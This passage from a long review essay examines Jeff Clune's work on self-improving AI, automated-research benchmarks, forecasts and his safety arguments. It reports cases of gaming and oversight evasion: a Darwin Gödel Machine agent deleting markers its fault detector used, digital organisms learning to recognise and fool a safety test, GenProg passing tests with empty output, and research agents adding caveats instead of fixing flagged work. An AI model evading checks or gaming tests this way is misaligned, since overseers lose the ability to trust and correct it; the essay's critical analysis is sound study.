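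Lu and colleagues also found that papers improved as the underlying language models did, but this finding relies on scores from their automated reviewer. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers, was 66% on papers from 2025, the same as for human reviewers in an earlier experiment. However, the program wrongly accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected. Human reviewers wrongly accepted 17%, but they turned down good papers more often than the program did. The upward trend in the program's scores may still be real, but acceptance by such a lenient reviewer is weak evidence that a paper is good.

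In UBC's *Researchers create an “AI Scientist” that conducts its own scientific research* (2026), Clune describes his hope for communities of AI scientists that build on one another's discoveries in an open-ended process.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues set a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (August 2026). They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished conference papers, one question per agent, and had the papers' original authors grade the results. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use, plus computing power for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the graders gave the agents' papers overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. When automated reviewers criticised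 the work, the agents added caveats instead of changing the research.

The authors knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Two papers are also a small sample, although one repeat with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ended in much the same way. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models. The results suggest that choosing what to do was harder for mid-2026 models than carrying it out.

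### Recursive's first results

Clune co-founded Recursive in January 2026. In July, Amazon announced a computing infrastructure deal with the company in *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI*. In the announcement, Clune's colleague Richard Socher called recursive self-improvement the "clearest path to superintelligence".

Recursive published its first results on 11 June in *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026). It describes a system that proposes an idea, implements it, runs an experiment, checks the result and uses it to choose the next idea. The system follows many lines of research at once and can combine the promising ones. Before accepting an improvement, it checks for cheating and random variation.

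The first benchmark, NanoChat Autoresearch, gives a small language model five minutes of training on one graphics processor (GPU). The score is in bits per byte, roughly the number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The previous best came from an online collaboration between several dozen people and hundreds of their agents. Recursive removed some minor cheats from that solution and averaged ten runs, which gave 0.9372. Its own system reached 0.9109. When the system started from an unoptimised model instead, it lowered the score from 1.059 to 0.9344, which still beat the online collaboration. Recursive acknowledges that the system may not have discovered these improvements independently, since the language models running the search may already have learned many of the techniques.

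The second benchmark, NanoGPT Speedrun, measures how long it takes to train a small model to a fixed level of performance. Recursive's system cut the record by about 3%, from 79.7 to 77.5 seconds. The third, SOL-ExecBench, consists of 235 GPU kernels, small programs that carry out the calculations inside AI models. A score of 1.0 means the kernels run at the hardware's estimated limit. Recursive raised the best average from 0.699 to 0.754.

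In the NanoChat task, the system changed both the network's architecture and the optimiser, the part of training that decides how to adjust the weights. These are the subjects of Clune's first two pillars, and changing them required more than choosing among a few numbers. The results do not establish that Recursive's open-ended methods were responsible, because the headline comparisons are with earlier records, not with a simpler search given the same models and computing power. In May, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) had reported that ordinary coding agents beat the human record on a related task. After about 10,000 runs, they reached the target in 2,930 training steps, compared with the human record of 2,990.

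It is also unclear how much these small tasks reveal about training large models. Prime Intellect, which reported on 153 runs with 18 models in *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, expressed little confidence that methods from such speedruns would work at scale. In a talk titled *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*, Socher (2026) distinguished short optimisation runs of this kind from research systems that truly improve themselves. Recursive's published results are of the first kind, because its system used much larger models to improve small models and kernels.

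### How much of AI research AI now does

The large AI companies offer stronger evidence for Clune's general expectation. Anthropic wrote in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. In May 2026 it reported that its model Claude had written 80% of its merged code, a figure that Salvaggio (2026) cites in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Writing code is only one part of research, though. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) describes coding agents that speed up the company's research but still perform unevenly.

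METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in one year as they previously would have in two. According to Salvaggio, METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. Salvaggio also points out that Anthropic commissioned the report and redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the estimate.

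People still make many of the larger decisions. OpenAI said in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue. That may be changing. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test of how Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Its choice matched human judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

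In 2019, Clune predicted that machines would take over work that AI researchers did by hand, and that is now happening. But he also expected the successful algorithm to start simple, and none of these systems does. They run on foundation models, which learned from human data and use a basic architecture that people designed, the transformer. Attention, the transformer's central mechanism, was on Clune's 2019 list of hand-made parts. The Darwin Gödel Machine, for example, needed Claude to make its first edit.

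One could describe the work at Anthropic and OpenAI as the manual approach carried out partly by machines, since agents and people together look for better components and combine them. Clune defined the manual approach by who does the work, so it becomes something like his own proposal as the human share falls. The record supports the version of that proposal with a fourth pillar much better than the original, because people built the first capable models, and those models then made automated research practical.

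### Does running code count as symbolic AI?

In June 2025, Marcus was still arguing that AI had not solved basic cognitive problems from his 2001 research, according to *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI* (Machine Learning Street Talk, 2025), his recorded debate with Daniel Kokotajlo and Dan Hendrycks.

But none of the systems described above is a neural network working alone. A Python interpreter meets Marcus's 2020 definition of symbol manipulation, so by that definition a language model that writes and runs Python is a neurosymbolic system. So is a model connected to a proof checker, a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Marcus could therefore claim coding agents as successes for hybrid systems, as he did with AlphaGo.

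The Darwin Gödel Machine gives this argument some support. Better code around an unchanged language model raised the score from 20% to 50%. The six imaginary test results also resemble GPT-2's mistake about the frogs, since in both cases a model produced a plausible answer without keeping track of what had happened. The remedy was partly symbolic, because ordinary code recorded which tools had run and checked the model's text against that record.

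The best reply is that engineers did not have to design those improvements. They supplied Python and two basic tools, and a neural network wrote the rest, which suggests the network had learned to use variables well enough to write working programs. Zhang and colleagues also note that newer models do well on existing coding benchmarks with simpler programs around them. This is some evidence against the expectation that the need for added structure will grow, although the team thinks harder tasks will still require tools, external memory and separate checks.

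Marcus's 2020 proposal also called for a large stock of knowledge and explicit models of a situation, and a code interpreter provides neither. Coding agents get most of their knowledge from training, and engineers don't have to give them a symbolic model of the world first. Their success supports his view that explicit operations are useful, but not the stronger view that engineers must also build in the knowledge. If every network that can run code counts as neurosymbolic, so do Clune's own systems, and the term no longer distinguishes his position from Marcus's.

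### The forecast for 2030

The evidence fits Clune's 2022 forecast, about what AI would be able to do, much better than his 2023 version, in which AI would actually be doing half of paid work.

METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, where length is the time a person would need. In March 2024, Claude 3 Opus could handle tasks of about four minutes, and The Next Web reports that the length has since doubled roughly every four months. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. If the doubling continued, 16 hours would become a 160-hour working month in a little over a year. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

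However, length is not the only thing that makes work difficult. Kirgis and colleagues' agents had time left when they handed in papers that fell short of their own standards. The studies also concern software and AI research, which suit current models unusually well, and nobody can calculate from them what share of all valuable work AI can do. Counting physical jobs could by itself determine whether AI reaches half. Even so, a 30% chance of reaching the capability threshold looks more reasonable now than it did in December 2022, and may be too low if the definition covers only work done on a computer.

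AI is much further from doing half of all paid work. Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index counted more than 3,000 kinds of work task in conversations with Claude, but the ten most common made up 24% of the conversations, and most of those ten involved coding. In just over half of the conversations, people were learning, refining something or getting feedback instead of handing over a whole task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 coding sessions and found that people usually decided what to do while Claude decided how to do it.

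Even within OpenAI, AI use has spread unevenly. By September, the company's researchers were working with coding agents throughout the day, and their use was growing faster than that of other teams. Most employers are unlikely to be ahead of OpenAI. Clune said in 2023 that AI would "probably" be doing half of paid work by around 2030. That looks too confident unless use elsewhere starts to grow as fast as it has among OpenAI's researchers.

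## What Clune says about safety

In the 2019 paper that proposed AI-generating algorithms, Clune wrote that they were more dangerous than the manual approach. He kept working on them and later co-founded Recursive. He defended both decisions partly by arguing that someone would do it anyway, which is a stronger reason to publish an idea than to build it.

### The 2019 warning

Clune worried most that anyone building an AI-GA is trying to start a runaway process. Other researchers expected AI to improve slowly and predictably, but someone building an AI-GA might use a great deal of computation with little result, then add one missing ingredient and set off an open-ended process without realising it until later. Clune wrote that this made the science-fiction story of a scientist who goes to sleep during an experiment and wakes to find sentient life "far more conceivable". He thought it unlikely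 to happen soon and expected to see signs of progress first, but he did not rule out a sudden jump.

He also expected people to have less control over the values of an AI produced by a search. The conditions that produce intelligence fastest might also produce bad values. Evolution on Earth relied on competition, and a simulated world that copied it could favour agents that deceive or attack one another, because those agents survive. A team might create such a world by accident. If people came to believe that fierce competition was faster, some would have a reason to use it despite the danger.

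An AI produced by an AI-GA may also be harder to understand than a hand-built one. Engineers who assemble a machine piece by piece have some idea of what each piece does, whereas an AI-GA would probably produce one very large black box. Clune himself weakened this argument. Neural networks were already hard to interpret in 2019, and he thought larger ones might become so opaque that the extra opacity of an AI-GA made no difference. The foundation models that followed support his caveat, since people designed their architecture and training but still cannot directly see what the models have learned.

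Clune also raised the concern that an AI-GA might make its simulated agents suffer, if they can feel, just as evolution caused an enormous amount of animal suffering on the way to human intelligence. He saw no good reason to assume that complex artificial agents would never feel. He asked whether researchers should ban algorithms that cause such suffering, even if the suffering helps to produce general AI, but left the question open.

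Clune gave three reasons for publishing anyway. First, he thought technology had done more good than harm, although he admitted this one could be an exception. Second, society can prepare better for a danger it knows about. Third, if AI-GAs are the fastest path to general AI, he found it hard to imagine that nobody would take it, because he struggled to think of a powerful technology people had declined to invent once they could. He added that very intelligent people had told him not to publish.

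### Control against creativity

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) explains why open-ended systems are hard to steer. It distinguishes what the experimenter wants, what the algorithm rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In ordinary machine learning, the reward is close to a direct translation of the goal, as when someone who wants an accurate classifier rewards accuracy. In an open-ended search, the reward is closer to a guess about which conditions will eventually produce good results. Evolution rewarded only survival and reproduction, and human intelligence was one of many results. Humans evolved desires for food and sex rather than for reproduction itself, and those desires now lead to obesity and coexist with birth control.

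Even a direct translation of the goal can go wrong. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. One concerns GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving new versions of it and giving more offspring to versions that pass more tests. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program that sometimes failed. Their tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order, so GenProg made the program return an empty list every time, which passed because it contained no numbers to be out of order.

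GenProg had a fixed goal, and engineers could correct the tests once they saw the trick. Another anecdote in the collection is closer to open-ended search. The computer scientist Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms that compete to copy themselves, and he wanted to prevent them from evolving to do so faster. After each mutation, he paused the system, measured the mutant in a separate test environment, and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed level for a while and then rose. The organisms had evolved to recognise the test's inputs and to stop replicating when they received them.

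Ofria changed the test inputs to match the normal ones. The organisms then evolved to randomize whether they performed the tasks that sped up their replication. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test and could still benefit from the task afterwards. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates down each family line and removing organisms as soon as they replicated faster than their ancestors. Selection kept whatever passed the test, without any intent to deceive on the organisms' part, which suggests that a safety check inside an evolving system will shape what evolves.

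Ecoffet and colleagues imagine two societies trying to develop the same technology. One lets scientists study anything and share everything, so it makes discoveries quickly, including some that help people build weapons. The other has a central agency that decides what scientists work on and what they may tell one another, which is safer but probably much slower. Ecoffet and colleagues do not conclude that more control is always better, and they do not explain how to get the benefits of the first society without the risks.

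It also argues that people may want artificial agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them. Much of what humans value, including justice, love and art, would disappear if everyone tried only to have as many descendants as possible. But in an AI-GA, people would set the incentives, as evolution did for humans, and agents that outgrew them might be pleased with the result while people were not. Ecoffet and colleagues recognise that safety may depend on whether the agents share human values or respect human beings. They suggest that if moral truths are objective, agents might reach the same moral judgements as people through reasoning, but philosophers disagree about whether such truths exist.

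People's interventions in natural evolution have had mixed results. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and an experiment produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. But cane toads, which people released in Australia to control a pest, did great damage to other wildlife and failed to control the pest. The paper proposes experiments to find out which outcome is more typical of open-ended algorithms. In one, researchers would run a search for a while, copy it, and continue each copy with different random numbers. If the copies produced similar results, people could hope to predict what the search would do. Another would test whether a search can find good solutions in some categories without ever finding any in a forbidden category. The paper makes few firm recommendations because hardly anyone had studied the problem.

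A later paper, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025), adds that guidance that works early on may stop working as the system changes, so people would have to keep revising the guidance. This would work against the aim of Clune's programme, which is to reduce the work people do.

### "We are not ready"

Clune ended his main talk at the 2022 debate by saying of AGI, "We are not ready", according to New Savanna. Marcus reports that Clune's second talk, on ethics, was about how bad actors might use AGI, and that Clune called preventing such misuse one of the most important questions facing humanity. In 2019, Clune had written mostly about AI that nobody controls. Misuse needs a different remedy, because an AI that does exactly what its user wants will also do what a criminal user wants.

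Marcus's talk was about what AI still could not do, but his account of the evening ends with a warning that existing AI was about to have a huge impact on society. He was also deeply worried about misinformation, a danger that the investor and AI researcher Kai-Fu Lee had described at the event. Lee feared that companies would use AI to mislead people individually for profit, and that others would use it to disrupt elections. Clune raised a similar concern in a 2023 article for the Canadian magazine *Maclean's*, listed on his CV, in which he warned that AI would help fraudsters deceive people on a new scale.

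Clune and Marcus therefore agreed that society should prepare for misuse without waiting for AGI, even though they disagreed about how soon it might arrive. Neither fraud nor misinformation requires AGI. Their agreement may not extend to particular laws, because someone who expects AGI soon has more reason to restrict the most capable models, while someone who doubts it may care more about the products people already use. They also emphasise different disasters. In a later post, Marcus wrote that human extinction might be "vanishingly unlikely", but that an incident killing at least 1% of the population seemed much more probable. Clune's 2019 paper compared dangerous AI to an asteroid that could end civilisation. He wrote that even a 1% chance of such an impact would justify planning for it, but he was not estimating the risk from AI.

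After the debate, Clune became more involved in policy. His CV lists a private conversation in 2023 about AI regulation with Chuck Schumer, then the US Senate majority leader. It also lists comments on a Council of Europe treaty. In 2024 he co-wrote *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, published in *Science*. His many co-authors included the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Clune describes the paper as a call for humanity to prioritise AI safety. He has advised the Canadian government on AI risks since 2025.

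In a January 2025 interview with the podcaster Tim Scarfe, Clune called for regulation of the most advanced models, democratic coalitions to govern AI, and global protocols for aligning AI's goals with human values. The last two proposals could conflict. A coalition of democracies would be easier to form than a worldwide agreement, but it would leave out China, whose companies build some of the strongest models.

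### Building what he warns about

The obvious objection to Clune is that he warns about self-improving AI while building it. His CV lists him as a scientific advisor from 2025 to 2026 to LawZero, the AI safety nonprofit Bengio launched, and as a co-founder of Recursive from January 2026. The CV does not describe his work at LawZero or explain why he left. Recursive's launch announcement, quoted in The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*, said AI improving itself through open-ended algorithms would be the fastest path to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. This is close to the runaway process Clune called his largest concern in 2019.

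Other developers face the same criticism. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026) accused Anthropic, a much larger company, of racing towards recursive self-improvement. In Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026), a physics professor called full autonomy for self-improving systems "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

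Clune may not have much time to make his approach safe. In July 2026 he told Der Spiegel that self-improving AI had about a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 50% chance within five (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). He was forecasting when the technology will arrive, not whether it will cause a catastrophe. The computer scientist Zitong Yang was more doubtful. He told Schlak that people still choose which code AI should improve, and that AI cannot yet judge its own results well enough. Those limits slow self-improvement, but they also keep people in a position to notice a dangerous change. A company that removes them will need another way to detect such changes.

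Clune published the essay *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* after founding Recursive. In it, he says he has lost sleep over the question and gives three reasons for continuing.

The first is that he expects the benefits to outweigh the risks. He hopes superintelligence will cure all diseases, create abundance and provide nearly free personal education, without further damage to the environment. Suppose that success would bring a benefit B, that failure would do harm H, and that the probability of failure is p. Building the technology is better than never building it if

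(1 − p)B > pH, or p < B/(B + H).

If the harm would be 99 times as large as the benefit, p has to be below 1%. Clune's essay gives no probability of catastrophe and does not say how he weighs the two outcomes, so readers cannot check his conclusion. The comparison also leaves out the option of building the AI later. During a delay, people whom AI could have saved would die, and Clune writes movingly about children with leukaemia. But a delay might also give researchers time to lower p.

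Clune's second reason is that humanity will inevitably build self-improving AI, so people who care about safety should help to build it. In 2019 he used a more tentative version of this argument to defend telling the public about a danger. The argument is weaker as a defense of building the technology. If self-improving AI is coming anyway, so are its benefits, and Clune's first reason no longer justifies taking part. His case then depends on whether his involvement makes the result safer. It might, if he is more careful than whoever would otherwise do the work. But Recursive also adds another well-funded competitor, which could make even an inevitable technology arrive sooner.

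The belief can also help make itself true. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, argues that there is not yet a clear framework for predicting what recursive self-improvement would lead to, and uses game theory to examine whether to start it when another party faces the same choice. For example, two companies might both prefer that neither started, but each would start if it expected the other to. They can both hold back as long as they trust each other. If each becomes convinced that the other will start anyway, both start, and the outcome looks inevitable afterwards.

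The third and most concrete reason is that, in Clune's view, open-ended algorithms can make AI safer. He and others at Recursive have already built some that look for faults in existing models. Rainbow Teaming, for example, generates many different prompts designed to make a model misbehave, and Automated Capability Discovery explores what a model can do. Such searches can find failures that no human tester would have thought to look for, and developers can then train the model to avoid them. But finding faults in a finished model is easier than controlling a system that keeps changing itself. Ofria's organisms evolved ways to get around two versions of his test, and one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents deleted the markers that its fault detector relied on.

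Clune promises that Recursive will prioritise safety and alignment, and expand that work "as needed" as the technology becomes more powerful. In the essay, he does not specify a capability at which the company would stop, an outside organisation to check its systems, or a share of its funding for safety.
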